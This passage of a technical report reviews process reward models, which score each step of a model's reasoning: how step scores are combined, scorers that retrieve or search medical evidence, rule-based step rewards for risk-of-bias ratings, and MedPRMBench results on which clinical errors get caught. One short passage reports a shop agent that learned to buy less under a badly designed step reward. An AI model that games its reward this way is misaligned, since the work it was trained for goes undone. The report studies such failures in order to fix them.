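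The product penalizes length because every score below 1 reduces it. Fifty steps at 0.98 multiply to 0.36. This penalty is sometimes right, because a longer chain has more chances to go wrong. Zhang, Shan and colleagues show that if each score is the probability that a step is correct given that all earlier steps were, the product is the probability that the whole chain is correct. But they had to train their PRM to produce such probabilities. If an ordinary PRM gives flawless steps only 0.90, a correct solution gets a lower product just for writing out more steps. The geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product for n steps, removes the penalty. It gives chain A 0.80 and chain B 0.90. *Grounding the Score* (2026), which tests PRMs on problems with images, found the geometric mean best or nearly best of five rules.

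The right rule also depends on what the labels measured. A PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels estimates at every step the chance that the solution will end in the right answer. If that chance is 0.90 at each of chain B's ten steps, it is still 0.90 at the end, and multiplying the scores would count the same doubt ten times. The last score is the natural choice, since it takes the whole solution into account. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) found that using the last score beat using the minimum or the product for a PRM trained on soft Monte Carlo labels, and noted that this amounts to using the PRM as an ORM.

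Human labels, by contrast, are about the step itself, so a high last score may mean only that the last step is fine. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) found that the last-step rule did not work very well for PRMs trained on PRM800K but did much better for PRMs trained on Math-Shepherd's labels. This casts some doubt on part of ThinkPRM's advantage. Khalifa and colleagues used the last-step rule for the discriminative PRM they trained on PRM800K, which may have made it look worse at choosing answers than it was.

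In other comparisons, the choice of rule mattered little. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) found that average accuracies under the last-step rule and the product were within about one percentage point of each other for three policy models. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) found that the mean performed slightly better than the minimum, but adopted the minimum on the grounds that a single error invalidates a proof.

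All these comparisons count right final answers, not how often the chosen chain contains a false step.

Where one false fact can do harm, the minimum step score is the most suitable measure of the whole chain, because high scores on other steps cannot offset a low one. For example, if one step in a 20-step chain invents a test result and scores 0.06 while the others each score 0.98, the mean is still high, at 0.93, but the minimum is 0.06.

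With the minimum, a single false alarm gives a good chain a low score. If a PRM wrongly gives low scores to 2% of correct steps, and these mistakes are independent, 64% of flawless 50-step chains will have at least one step wrongly scored low. The minimum therefore also tends to penalize longer chains, because the PRM has more chances to make a mistake. No rule for combining scores helps when the PRM scores a false step highly.

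### What the scores are for

The simplest use of a combined score is best-of-N selection. The main alternative builds on self-consistency, which means sampling many solutions and taking the most common final answer. In the score-weighted version, each solution's vote counts in proportion to its score, and the winning answer is

a* = argmax_a Σᵢ 1[aᵢ = a] · scoreᵢ,

which is the answer whose solutions have the largest total score. Suppose a model writes six solutions to a dosing question. Three of them say 12 mg, with scores of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.3. Two say 8 mg, with 0.7 and 0.6, and one says 5 mg, with 0.9. Self-consistency picks 12 mg, the weighted vote picks 8 mg (a total of 1.3) and best-of-N picks 5 mg.

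*SCAN* (2025) found that weighted voting beat best-of-N when both used the minimum rule. Khalifa and colleagues used weighted voting in most of their tests, but ranked solutions directly on problems from AIME, a hard competition, because direct ranking worked better there for every scorer. A vote chooses only a final answer, so someone still has to decide which of the two 8 mg solutions the doctor should read.

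A PRM can also guide a search while the policy model is still writing. In Khalifa and colleagues' version of beam search, the policy model proposes four possible next steps for each of several partial solutions. The PRM scores these steps, and the search continues from the best ones for up to 20 steps. On a sample of MATH500 problems, this search was about 5 percentage points more accurate with a small ThinkPRM than with a discriminative PRM.

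A generative PRM can send its critique back to the policy model, which then revises its solution. *GenPRM* reports that three rounds of critique and revision raised average accuracy on four mathematics tests from 45.7% to 51.5%. When the policy models critiqued their own solutions, they reached only 46.1%.

Developers also use step scores to filter training data. Filtering by the minimum step score rejects any solution with a low-scoring step, so it can catch lucky guesses that a check of the final answer would miss. When Khalifa and colleagues selected critiques for training ThinkPRM, the 65,000 that matched human labels on every step produced a clearly better PRM than 128,000 that only had to reach the right overall verdict.

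In reinforcement learning, step scores can determine which parts of a solution the training algorithm encourages. Many systems reward every step equally, according to the final result. Zhang, Shan and colleagues instead reward each step with the logarithm of its score. If chain A's scores were the kind of probabilities that their method requires, its five rewards would be −0.05, −0.03, −0.92, −0.04 and −0.06, so nearly all the penalty would fall on the third step. The rewards add up to −1.10, the logarithm of the scores' product, 0.33. Because no reward is above zero, the policy model can't raise its total by adding steps, which it could do if the algorithm added up the scores themselves. An older paper, *Let's Reinforce Step by Step* (2023), combines the scores into one reward for the whole solution and tests several ways of doing so, including taking the minimum.

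Training on raw scores can also reinforce the wrong behavior. In Fan and colleagues' simulated shop, the untrained agent usually bought the wrong product, so purchases averaged 0.08, while searches averaged 0.46. When the team rewarded steps for scoring above the overall average, the agent learned to buy less. In a pilot run, purchases fell from 39 to 23 in 128 episodes after three rounds of training. The team fixed this by comparing purchases only with other purchases and searches only with other searches.

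Finally, a PRM can flag individual steps for a person to check, which doesn't require a combined score. This use is closest to what a clinic or law firm needs. With a threshold of 0.5, the reviewer of chain A would see a flag on step 3 and could look up that claim without rereading the whole chain. A generative PRM can also show its critique, which gives the reviewer a starting point, although the critique can be wrong too.

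## How can a scorer check facts it does not know?

A PRM that uses no outside source can only compare a step with what it learned in training. If the policy model has learned something false, the PRM may have learned it too, because developers often build both from the same language model or from models trained on much the same text.

Suppose a doctor asks a model whether to refer a patient with severe Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the bowel, for a stem cell transplant. One step of the answer is "stem cell transplantation brings severe Crohn's disease into remission." Case reports had suggested that transplants help some patients, but a randomized trial by Hawkey and colleagues in 2015 found no significant gain in sustained remission. A PRM trained mostly on those case reports would probably give this step a high score.

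Sampling more solutions can make the problem worse. If 5% of solutions contain a falsehood that the PRM scores above everything else, best-of-N picks one of them 34% of the time with eight solutions and almost always with 128. In *PRO-Step*, Kim, Lee and Kim (2026) found a similar pattern on questions that a model answers by searching Wikipedia. Two existing PRMs, one for mathematics and one for several subjects, chose among up to 128 solutions. Their choices got worse as the number grew, and often did worse than a simple majority vote. Kim and colleagues think the PRMs gave high scores to plausible solutions with invented facts. But neither PRM was built for reasoning mixed with search results, which could also explain some of the decline.

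Researchers have mainly tried giving the scorer documents before it judges, letting it search while it judges, or replacing it with fixed rules.

### Retrieving evidence before scoring

In *Med-PRM*, Yun, Sohn and colleagues (2025) took the first approach. They started with 11,678 medical questions, mostly from MedQA, a set based on the US medical licensing exam, and had a language model write 16 solutions to each. A retriever then searched four collections: clinical guidelines, medical textbooks, the clinical reference StatPearls, and texts on rare diseases. It took 100 passages from each, and a second model ranked all 400 and kept the top 32. The PRM receives as many of these as fit into 3,072 tokens.

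Gemini 2.0 Flash, a general-purpose model from Google, labelled each step 1 or 0 after reading the passages, the question and the correct answer. This cost about $20. Yun and colleagues then trained a model with 8 billion parameters to predict the labels from the same passages, without the correct answer. The score for step i becomes

rᵢ = R(D, p, τ₁…τᵢ),

which is the usual formula with the retrieved documents D added. The lowest step score serves as the score for the whole solution.

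In answering one MedQA question, the policy model writes that a posterior urethral valve, a blockage in a fetus's urinary tract, can cause an excess of amniotic fluid. It actually causes a shortage, because the fetus can't pass urine normally. Med-PRM is given a retrieved passage containing this fact, and its scores drop sharply at that step. A PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels, with no retrieved passages, gives the same step a fairly high score.

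To check the labels, a physician and two senior medical students marked 180 steps from solutions to six questions. Gemini's labels correlated with theirs at 0.74 on easy questions and 0.71 on hard ones. For hard Monte Carlo labels, the correlation was 0.70 on the easy questions but only 0.31 on the hard ones. The test covered only six questions, and it assessed Gemini's labels, not the PRM's scores.

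Gemini's labels also depend partly on the final answer. Its instructions described the solutions as wrong and required a 0 for any explanation that didn't match the correct answer. This helps Gemini find errors, but a sound step towards a wrong diagnosis may get a 0.

Yun and colleagues tested Med-PRM mainly by having it choose among 64 solutions. The table gives average accuracy on seven medical tests, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the policy model. A single solution from that model was right 64.8% of the time.

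| Scorer | Best-of-64 | Score-weighted vote |
|---|---|---|
| None (self-consistency) | – | 70.0% |
| PRM trained on hard Monte Carlo labels | 67.5% | 70.6% |
| PRM trained on soft Monte Carlo labels | 69.0% | 71.0% |
| Med-PRM | 72.4% | 72.7% |

Med-PRM was the only one of these PRMs to beat a simple vote in best-of-N selection. Some of its advantage came from the labels, because a version with Gemini's labels but no retrieved passages also beat the Monte Carlo PRMs. Adding the passages improved it further.

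In the best-known result, Yun and colleagues used Med-PRM with a medical model called Meerkat-8B to get 80.4% on MedQA, the first score above 80% for a model of that size. A single Meerkat solution was right 66.7% of the time, and a simple vote among 64 raised this to 76.0%, so about two-thirds of the gain came from voting. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 94.0% in the same comparison without any PRM. These figures measure correct exam answers rather than how well Med-PRM catches false steps, which Wu and colleagues have since tested on MedPRMBench.

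Med-PRM would check the claim about Crohn's disease against its four collections of guidelines and reference works, so it could use the 2015 trial only if one of those documents mentioned it. The retriever's query could also cause a problem, because when Med-PRM is in use, the query combines the question with one randomly chosen solution. If that solution includes the false claim that transplants work, the retriever will search for text that resembles the claim.

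### Searching while judging

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, object that Med-PRM retrieves its documents only once, before examining any of the reasoning. It therefore can't look up a doubtful claim that appears in step 5, for example. They also object that a score alone gives a doctor no reason to accept or reject it.

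Their verifier, Med-TIV, writes an analysis and can pause at any point to query a search engine. The engine returns three passages from a collection of about 24 million, nearly all abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical research, with some textbook extracts. Med-TIV reads them, continues its analysis and may search again. It ends with a 1 if it finds no errors in the reasoning and a 0 if it does.

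To check the claim about Crohn's disease, Med-TIV could search for randomized trials of stem cell transplants and find the abstract of the 2015 study. But a vaguer query might return three encouraging case reports, and Med-TIV could then stop searching.

Med-TIV gives one verdict on the whole solution, so it isn't a PRM in the usual sense. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning on 20,000 solutions per round from the Med-PRM dataset, without the step labels. The reward was 1 if the verdict matched the label for the whole solution and the output followed the required format. They call these labels human-annotated, but Yun and colleagues describe human marks on only 180 steps. The labels probably record whether the final answer was right, which would make Med-TIV an ORM that searches and explains its verdicts. In that case, training would reward it for approving the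 earlier immature teratoma chain, even though that chain includes an invented AFP test.

The team made training more efficient by dropping solutions that were too easy or too hard to judge. They had the current verifier judge each solution several times, and kept the solution only if some verdicts were right and others wrong. If the verdicts were all right or all wrong, every attempt would earn the same reward, and the algorithm would learn nothing from comparing them.

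In the main test, a model with 7 billion parameters wrote 32 solutions to each question. Med-TIV discarded the ones it judged faulty, and the final answer was chosen by a vote among the rest. This method scored 75.3% on MedQA, compared with 66.4% for a simple vote and 70.0% for Med-PRM. Med-TIV also reached 72.1% with four solutions per question, which the team describes as an eightfold gain in efficiency. That figure counts only the computation used to write solutions, but Med-TIV also uses more to judge each one.

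The comparison may also be unfair to Med-PRM. Zhang, Wang and colleagues gave it the same collection and three-passage limit as their own system to keep conditions equal, but Yun and colleagues had designed it to read many more passages, including clinical guidelines.

Searching itself seems to have helped only a little. In a separate comparison, training without a search tool raised MedQA accuracy from 61.0% to 69.6%, and adding the tool raised it to 70.5%. With a stronger policy model, AlphaMed-7B, the tool added 1.0 points. One point is about 13 questions on MedQA's test set, so the gain could easily be chance. The paper calls retrieval essential for questions that depend on specialist knowledge, but these results only weakly support that. Exam questions may be a poor test of retrieval, since they mostly cover established knowledge that appears many times in a language model's training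 data.

Searching is also limited by the verifier's existing knowledge, as the paper's worked example shows. A man with bladder cancer develops ringing in the ears a week after chemotherapy, and the policy model attributes this to a taxane, a type of cancer drug that it associates with hearing damage. Med-TIV identifies cisplatin as the usual treatment for this cancer, searches for its side effects, and correctly rejects the solution. But it identified cisplatin before it searched. A verifier without that knowledge might have searched for "taxane hearing loss" and found some support for the wrong answer.

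### Replacing the judge with rules

Both remedies still rely on a language model to read the evidence and judge the step. In *Beyond Outcome Verification*, Pronesti, Belz and Hou (2026) instead use a program with fixed rules, which they call a Verifiable Process Reward Model. It extends verifiable rewards from the final answer to each step.

They apply it to the risk of bias in medical studies, meaning the chance that flaws in a study's design distorted its result. Reviewers at Cochrane, an organization that publishes reviews of medical evidence, rate this risk with standard questions. For randomization, Pronesti and colleagues turn the questions into a short decision tree:

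1. Does the paper report how it assigned patients to groups? If not, the risk is moderate.
2. Was the method truly random? If not, the risk is high.
3. Could anyone have predicted the next assignment? If so, the risk is moderate.
4. Did the groups probably differ at the start? If so, the risk is high. Otherwise it is low.

The policy model reads the paper, answers each question in a fixed format and states the overall risk. The program then computes

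R = Σₜ (a · [right question at step t] + b · [right answer at step t]) + [right overall risk],

where each bracket is 1 if true and 0 if false, and a and b are weights chosen in advance.

For the 2015 trial of transplants for Crohn's disease, which is in their data, the reference answers are that the paper reports its assignment method, the method was random, nobody could predict the assignments and the groups were similar, so the risk is low. Suppose both weights are 1 and a model gets only the second answer wrong, calling the method non-random. If it then follows the tree to the conclusion "high", it scores 4 + 3 + 0 = 7. If it answers "low" anyway, it scores 8. The reward therefore doesn't directly require the conclusion to follow from the steps, although a model that gets every part right will be consistent.

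These rules serve a different purpose from the other two remedies. They can help establish whether the trial deserves trust, but someone still has to read its findings to learn whether transplants work.

Pronesti and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,400 examples and tested it on 1,846 others from Cochrane reviews. The F1 score is the average over the three risk levels.

| Reward used in training | Accuracy | F1 |
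|---|---|---|
| No training | 32.9% | 31.6 |
| Step rules only | 40.2% | 35.3 |
| Overall risk only | 81.5% | 70.2 |
| Overall risk and Med-PRM's step scores | 76.8% | 53.4 |
| Overall risk and a language model's step scores | 78.2% | 56.1 |
| Overall risk and step rules | 87.9% | 76.7 |

The step rules added 6.4 points of accuracy to a reward for the overall risk, but achieved little on their own. The results with the two learned scorers were worse than with no step scores. (The paper's own figures contradict its statement that these scorers substantially improved on outcome-only training.) Med-PRM was a poor fit for this job because Yun and colleagues trained it on exam questions and on inputs of at most 4,096 tokens, while these studies average nearly 13,000.

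The rules also made the reasoning more consistent. After training, the model's overall rating followed from its own answers in 89.5% of cases, compared with 50.7% for the much larger Llama 3.1 405B without such training. The gains in accuracy were smaller on two other test sets, at 2.1 points on a separate set of Cochrane reviews and 3.9 points on reviews from elsewhere.

Pronesti and colleagues also offer a proof that this training favours correct reasoning. The algorithm compares each solution's reward with the average for its group. If a share p of solutions is correct, and correct and incorrect solutions earn μ_c and μ_i on average, then a correct solution beats the group average by

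μ_c − [p·μ_c + (1 − p)·μ_i] = (1 − p)(μ_c − μ_i).

This is positive whenever μ_c is larger than μ_i. But the proof assumes that μ_c is larger, so it applies to any reward that favours correct solutions on average, including one from a decent learned PRM.

The more serious difficulty is that the reference answers may be wrong. The program compares answers without error, but a language model, Llama 3.1 405B, wrote the reference answers. The researchers gave it each paper and the Cochrane reviewers' rating, and asked for steps that would justify the rating. For a low-risk study, the model could do this without reading the paper, because only one set of answers in the decision tree leads to "low". Two master's students checked 20 examples and found 96.7% of the answers correct. That is reassuring, but the reference answers still depend on a language model's factual judgement.

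The method is also limited to training. A new study has no reference answers, so the program can check whether a model's conclusion follows from its answers but not whether the model read the paper correctly.

The approach is stronger where a program can verify claims independently. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) applies a similar method to chess and mathematics. A program extracts specific claims from each piece of reasoning and checks them against the rules, a solver or a chess engine. The reward is a weighted average of the results, and no language model is used as a judge during training.

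### Scoring how the reasoning uses evidence

PRO-Step and a medical system called FaithMed keep a language model as the judge, but give it written criteria for how a step should use its sources.

Kim and colleagues argue that each step needs to be both logically valid and supported by evidence. Their PRM explains its reasoning and then gives a single label, 1 or 0, so a 0 alone doesn't show whether the logic or the evidence failed. To train it, they had QwQ-32B label about 110,000 steps under strict instructions. A step was bad by default, and any claim that didn't appear in the retrieved documents counted as invented, even if QwQ-32B's own knowledge supported it. The last rule directly addresses shared false beliefs, but it also rejects some true claims.

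The resulting PRM chose answers better than the two that struggled with 128 solutions. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several articles, a vote weighted by its scores got an F1 (here a measure of word overlap with the correct answer) of 59.5, compared with 54.6 for a simple vote. The gains on two other datasets were 1.6 and 2.6 points.

The labels are least reliable for pure reasoning steps. Claude Opus 4.7 relabelled 500 steps under the same instructions and agreed with QwQ-32B on 91% of final answers and 77% of searches, but on only 56% of reasoning steps. Chance-corrected agreement on the reasoning steps was 0.12, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Only 50 of the 500 steps were reasoning steps, but they are the closest to what a PRM normally scores.

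*FaithMed* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) takes its criteria from evidence-based medicine, the practice of basing treatment on a critical reading of research. Clinicians helped write 26 yes-or-no criteria, which automatic editing and a final expert review reduced to 15. These cover five tasks: asking a clear clinical question, finding evidence, appraising it, applying it to the case, and reviewing the decision. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite judges each step only on the criteria relevant to it, so a search isn't marked down for failing to review the decision.

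The team used these scores, along with a reward for the right answer, to train two small models that can search for evidence. Across seven medical tests, the larger one answered 61.2% of questions correctly, compared with 56.5% when it was rewarded only for right answers. The smaller one improved from 41.0% to 47.8%.

The models' use of evidence also improved, but from a low level. The larger model's score for applying evidence to the case rose from 23.3 to 41.4 out of 100, and its score for reviewing the decision rose from 9.0 to 19.1. The training rewarded these same criteria, so some improvement was to be expected, but the model still failed most of them.

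In the Crohn's example, FaithMed's criteria would favour a step in which the model found the 2015 trial, noted that a randomized trial is stronger evidence than case reports, and considered whether the trial's patients resembled this patient. That is closer to what a careful doctor would do than checking whether some passage supports the claim.

### What grounding still misses

The source may be wrong or out of date. A 2014 textbook could cite the early case reports on Crohn's disease but not the trial that followed, and a PRM that relied on it would approve the false step. Med-PRM ranks passages by relevance, which doesn't favour the newer of two guidelines. Zhang, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Med-TIV's collection may lack recent findings, information on rare diseases and regional guidelines. Kim and colleagues searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. Risk-of-bias ratings could in principle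 help a verifier weigh conflicting studies, but none of these papers combines such ratings with a verifier.

A statement can also be true in general but wrong for the patient. In the bladder cancer case, evidence that taxanes can damage hearing wouldn't show that this man had received one. Guidelines and research abstracts contain nothing about the individual, so a scorer also has to compare the step with the patient's record. Without that check, a textbook passage explaining that some germ cell tumours raise AFP could seem to support an invented report of a raised AFP level that nobody measured.

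Omissions are even harder to catch, because a PRM can only score steps that exist. A chain of reasoning could describe the possible benefits of a transplant accurately and never mention that the treatment suppresses the immune system and can lead to fatal infections. Every step would be true and well supported, so even the minimum step score would be high. A verifier that judges the whole solution could notice the gap, but Med-TIV is instructed only to look for errors. Fixed rules do better, because a model that skips one of the four questions about randomization loses marks, but the program can't notice a problem that no question covers.

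Finding errors can also be quite different from judging overall quality. Wang (2025) describes a PRM for clinical notes that could tell gold-standard notes from ones with errors 98.8% of the time, but picked the note that physicians preferred 56.2% of the time. Physicians may care about completeness, style or length, which a search for false statements would not measure.

Finally, many tasks have no written rules to turn into a program. Assessing risk of bias is unusual because reviewers have already agreed on the questions, the permitted answers and how to combine them. Pronesti and colleagues accept that their method may not help with tasks that lack well-defined intermediate steps. Diagnosis often lacks them. Two competent doctors can order different tests, consider the possibilities in a different order and still reach the same correct conclusion. A program that required one fixed sequence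 would mark one of them wrong.

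## How well do they catch errors in medicine, finance and law?

Medicine has by far the best evidence, because MedPRMBench directly measures how many wrong steps a scorer catches. In finance and law, researchers have mostly measured whether a PRM leads to more right answers, which it can do without being good at finding errors.

### A medical test built from planted errors

MedPRMBench, the source of the AFP example, has 6,500 test questions. Each comes with a correct chain of reasoning and a copy with planted errors, and every step is labeled, for a total of 113,910 labels. Wu and colleagues took the questions from seven existing medical question sets and kept those that a small model, GPT-4o-mini, got wrong at least half the time. Experts wrote 57% of the original chains and language models wrote the rest. The copies with planted errors have 9.6 steps on average, of which 3.3 are wrong.

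The team recruited 86 physicians from top-tier Chinese hospitals to review the chains. One physician marked each chain and, in nearly all cases, a different one checked the marks. For 1,000 questions, two physicians also marked the chains independently. They agreed on 84.7% of steps, with a chance-corrected agreement (κ) of 0.69. That is fairly good for clinical judgements, but the two doctors still disagreed on about one step in seven.

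The physicians also found mistakes in 12.2% of the chains that were supposed to be correct. The rate was higher for chains by experts (17.7%) than for chains by language models (5.3%).

The team accepted a physician's correction only if at least two of three language models supported it. Otherwise, they dropped the question, which removed 1,600 questions, about a tenth of the total. Some of the physicians' corrections may have been wrong, but the test now lacks the cases where physicians and models disagreed most, which probably makes it easier for models.

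### Similar scores, different mistakes

Wu and colleagues tested 20 general-purpose or medical language models by prompting them to mark each step. They also tested Med-PRM, the PRM that reads retrieved medical documents, and trained their own PRM from Qwen3-8B on 6,870 separate questions with errors planted in the same way. The table shows some of the results on the corrupted chains.

| Scorer | PRMScore | Wrong steps caught | Correct steps accepted |
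|---|---|---|---|
| PRM trained on MedPRMBench | 86.6 | 75.7% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5.4, prompted | 75.4 | 79.0% | 74.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, prompted | 73.7 | 82.5% | 69.1% |
| Med-PRM | 56.1 | 83.8% | 39.9% |
| QwQ-32B, prompted | 39.0 | 85.7% | 15.9% |

GPT-5.4 was the best of the prompted models, though it is no longer among the strongest available. It caught slightly more errors than the trained PRM, but it wrongly flagged a quarter of the correct steps, while the trained PRM flagged about a twentieth.

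The trained PRM probably leads partly because it has learned what the benchmark counts as an error. For example, the benchmark counts an unnecessary scan as an error, but a prompted model might reasonably not flag it. On chains that contain an unnecessary step, GPT-5.4's PRMScore falls to 68.0, while the trained PRM's is 87.5.

Med-PRM flagged 60% of correct steps, which would make it exhausting to use. But the comparison may be unfair, because the team converted the chains to its own PRM's input format. That format has no place for retrieved passages, so Med-PRM apparently ran without the documents it was designed to use.

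QwQ-32B rejected nearly everything here, which is surprising because it was better than any version of GenPRM at finding errors in mathematics. Wu and colleagues required exactly one label per step, which may have hurt its performance because it normally reasons at length before it answers.

The trained PRM caught 81.3% of wrong steps in the chains based on expert reasoning, but only 69.1% in those based on model-written reasoning. The lower figure matters more for most uses, because a PRM will usually judge text that a model wrote.

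Physicians' corrections to the training data improved the PRM. The team trained it three times with the corrections and three times without. On average, the corrections raised error recall from 70.1% to 76.7% and reduced the share of error-free chains with a false alarm from 5.6% to 2.1%.

### Which errors get through

The trained PRM's error recall varies widely with the type of error:

| Planted error | Share of wrong steps caught |
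|---|---|
| Wrong quantity, such as a dose | 97.5% |
| Dismissing a reasonable alternative | 96.8% |
| Following a distracting detail | 95.5% |
| Unnecessary step | 94.6% |
| Circular argument | 91.5% |
| Invented information | 86.4% |
| Overconfident claim that contradicts the case | 86.3% |
| Too few possible diagnoses | 84.9% |
| Knowledge that doesn't apply to this patient | 81.0% |
| Wrong timing or sequence | 73.6% |
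| Contradiction between steps | 71.3% |
| Missed safety check | 68.8% |
| Wrong medical fact | 67.2% |
| Missing prerequisite | 53.4% |

Wrong medical facts are the most common error in the test and the closest to what this report calls a failure of step-level factuality. The PRM misses a third of them, even though it was trained on thousands of similar examples.

Missing prerequisites are the hardest errors to catch. In one of the team's examples, a reasoning chain recommends a CT scan with contrast dye but never mentions checking the patient's kidney function. Nothing in that step is false, so the PRM has to detect the missing check, whereas a wrong dose is visible in the step itself.

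Omissions are hard to detect outside medicine too. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) planted errors in models' chains of reasoning about images and asked a model to check each chain five times. The model detected the contradictions every time, but even with five checks it detected only 42% of the omissions.

More training examples help models catch some kinds of omissions. Wu and colleagues compared training sets of equal size and found that including chains with a missed safety check raised recall on that error by 20 points. Including chains with a missing prerequisite raised recall on that error by only 7 points. The share of error-free chains with a false alarm also rose, by 1.6 and 1.3 points respectively. The overall PRMScore barely changed, so a developer who tracked only that score would have overlooked the large gain in detecting missed safety checks.

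### Does the PRM read the patient's case?

The trained PRM catches 86.4% of steps with invented information, but it may not be checking each step against the question. Wu and colleagues replaced each question with an unrelated one from the same source and left the reasoning unchanged, so the reasoning no longer matched the patient in the question. The PRM gave the same verdict on 96.7% of steps. For steps with a missed safety check, 92.7% of verdicts stayed the same, even though these checks often depend on the patient's allergies or other drugs.

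The team notes that this isn't a test of accuracy, because the original labels no longer apply once the question has changed. But a scorer that compared each step with the patient's details should have rejected many steps it had accepted before. The PRM probably relies mostly on the chain itself, which often repeats facts from the case, and on how planted errors tend to read.

A simpler experiment supports the second part of that explanation. The team trained a basic classifier on word frequencies and showed it each step without the question or the other steps. On a sample that matched correct and wrong steps for length and position, it reached a PRMScore of 67.6, compared with about 50 for guessing, so some of the errors are recognizable from their wording alone. The benchmark contains only planted errors. Errors that models make unprompted may not have the same wording, so we can't tell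 from these results how many of those the PRM would catch.

### What the rates could mean for a reviewer

As an illustration, suppose a clinician uses the trained PRM to screen 1,000 steps of reasoning, of which 5% are wrong. (The 5% is invented.) With the rates from the corrupted chains:

- The PRM catches 75.7% of the 50 wrong steps, or about 38, and misses 12.
- It wrongly flags 4.8% of the 950 correct steps, or about 46.

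The clinician would see 84 flags, and fewer than half would be justified. The PRM would also miss 12 errors, and it would miss some kinds more often than others. If all 50 errors were wrong medical facts, it would miss about 16, and if all were missing prerequisites, about 23.

The estimate of 46 false alarms is probably too high, because these rates come from chains that contain errors. A correct step in such a chain often builds on a wrong one, which makes it harder to judge. The PRM raises an alarm in only 2.0% of error-free chains. If the 50 wrong steps were clustered as in the benchmark, with about three per affected chain, they would fall in about 15 chains. The PRM would then raise about seven false alarms, and most of its flags would mark real errors.

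So the burden on the clinician depends heavily on how errors are distributed, as well as how common they are. A hospital would have to measure both on its own cases. It would then know how many errors the PRM flags, but not whether patients do better. MedPRMBench measures agreement with labels, and Wu and colleagues warn against using it alone to decide whether to deploy a system in a clinic.

### From mathematics to medicine and back

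PRMs for mathematics miss most clinical errors. Wu and colleagues tried to reproduce the published ProcessBench results of six such PRMs, and reported medical results only for the three that passed this check. The best of these, the Qwen team's 7-billion-parameter PRM, caught 31.7% of clinical errors and accepted 94.5% of correct steps. The other two caught only about 5% of errors. The medical PRM caught more than twice as many errors as the Qwen PRM and accepted about the same share of correct steps.

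The medical PRM did better in the other direction, from medicine to mathematics. Without any training on mathematical step labels, it scored 55.3 on ProcessBench and 64.3 on PRMBench, ranking fourth among ten PRMs on both. Before its medical training, the same model had scored 10.8 and 29.6.

The transfer that Wu and colleagues call asymmetric is weak evidence that medical training generalizes better than mathematical training, because much of the medical PRM's mathematical ability probably came from its base model, Qwen3-8B. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained on the same medical data, did slightly better on the medical test, with a PRMScore of 87.2, but scored only 25.2 on ProcessBench. Although it placed fourth, the Qwen-based medical PRM caught only 24.7% of wrong steps on PRMBench.

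### Catching errors and choosing answers

Wu and colleagues tested whether a PRM that finds errors well also chooses good answers. They had three policy models each write 64 solutions to every question in MedQA and in MedMCQA, a set based on Indian medical entrance exams, and scored each solution by its worst step.

Best-of-N selection with the trained PRM was less accurate than self-consistency (a simple vote among sampled answers) in five of the six combinations of policy model and question set. In the worst case, accuracy fell from 75.8% to 70.1%. Weighting the votes by the PRM's scores beat the simple vote in all six combinations, but by only 0.24 to 1.10 percentage points. Only the largest gain was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

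Med-PRM had the opposite results, doing poorly on MedPRMBench but beating a simple vote at best-of-64 in its developers' own tests. The training labels may explain the difference. Med-PRM's labels depend partly on the final answer, while Wu and colleagues' labels mark errors whether or not they change the answer.

*MAPLE* (Fan, Pu and colleagues, 2026) uses a medical PRM, Med-PRM, to train a model on questions that have no answer key. The model writes several solutions to each question, a vote weighted by Med-PRM's scores picks a likely answer, and reinforcement learning rewards the solutions that reached it. With best-of-N selection, this training raised MedQA accuracy from 71.4% to 73.0%. Those percentages would fit a sample of 126 questions, in which case the gain would be two questions. With a simple vote, MedQA accuracy stayed at 68.3%. Gains on three other medical tests were larger,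 at 3 to 6.5 points with best-of-N. However, the reward depends only on the final answer, and the team didn't test whether the steps became more accurate.

### Checking clinical notes

Much medical paperwork, unlike exam questions, has no answer key. In *Process-Supervised Reward Models for Verifying Clinical Note Generation*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) built the PRM for clinical notes mentioned in the previous section. It checks the doctor's assessment and plan in notes that a language model drafts from transcripts of doctor-patient conversations.

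The team worked with physicians to define the steps. The name of each medical problem is one step, and so is each sentence about it. After each problem, an extra step with no text from the note receives a score for completeness. Another such step scores the completeness of the whole note, and a final one scores its overall quality. The completeness steps give the PRM a place to record omissions, which an ordinary PRM lacks.

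In one example, a patient has neck pain after a car accident. A faulty note leaves out the MRI scan the doctor planned, and the completeness step for that problem scores 0.11. The same note lists the patient's return visit as in a month instead of a week, and that sentence scores 0.007.

To create training data, Wang, Gao and colleagues started with 1,272 synthetic conversations and reference notes, which an earlier Gemini model had written in a format physicians recommended. Gemini Pro 1.5 then wrote sentences that misstated the conversation, invented something nobody had mentioned, or were too vague to help. The team swapped these into the notes at random and deleted other sentences to make notes incomplete. It also paraphrased some correct sentences so the PRM wouldn't learn to treat any change of wording as an error.

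In each of 80 cases, the PRM had to pick the reference note from a group in which the other notes contained planted errors. It succeeded 98.8% of the time, compared with 93.8% for Gemini Pro 1.5, a difference of four cases. The paper's main results don't include the share of wrong sentences that the PRM flags.

The PRM picked the note that physicians preferred 56.2% of the time. Guessing would have given 33%, since there were three notes to choose from. Gemini Pro 1.5 got 50.0%, or five fewer cases out of 80. The PRM's figure is probably a little high, because the team reported the version that did best on this same test.

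Nine physicians also took part in a blind comparison. A model wrote 2,000 notes for the same conversation, each version of the PRM selected one, and at least three physicians compared the selected notes. They preferred those selected by versions that had done well on both earlier tests. A version's agreement with physicians' preferences seemed to matter more than its ability to spot planted errors. This comparison is closer to clinical work than an exam is, but it only compared versions of the PRM with each other, so the study doesn't establish that using a PRM makes notes safer.

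### Finance

Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained Fin-PRM, the main financial PRM, on 3,000 chains of reasoning. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 wrote the chains to answer multiple-choice questions from CFLUE, a Chinese financial benchmark whose questions come with expert explanations.

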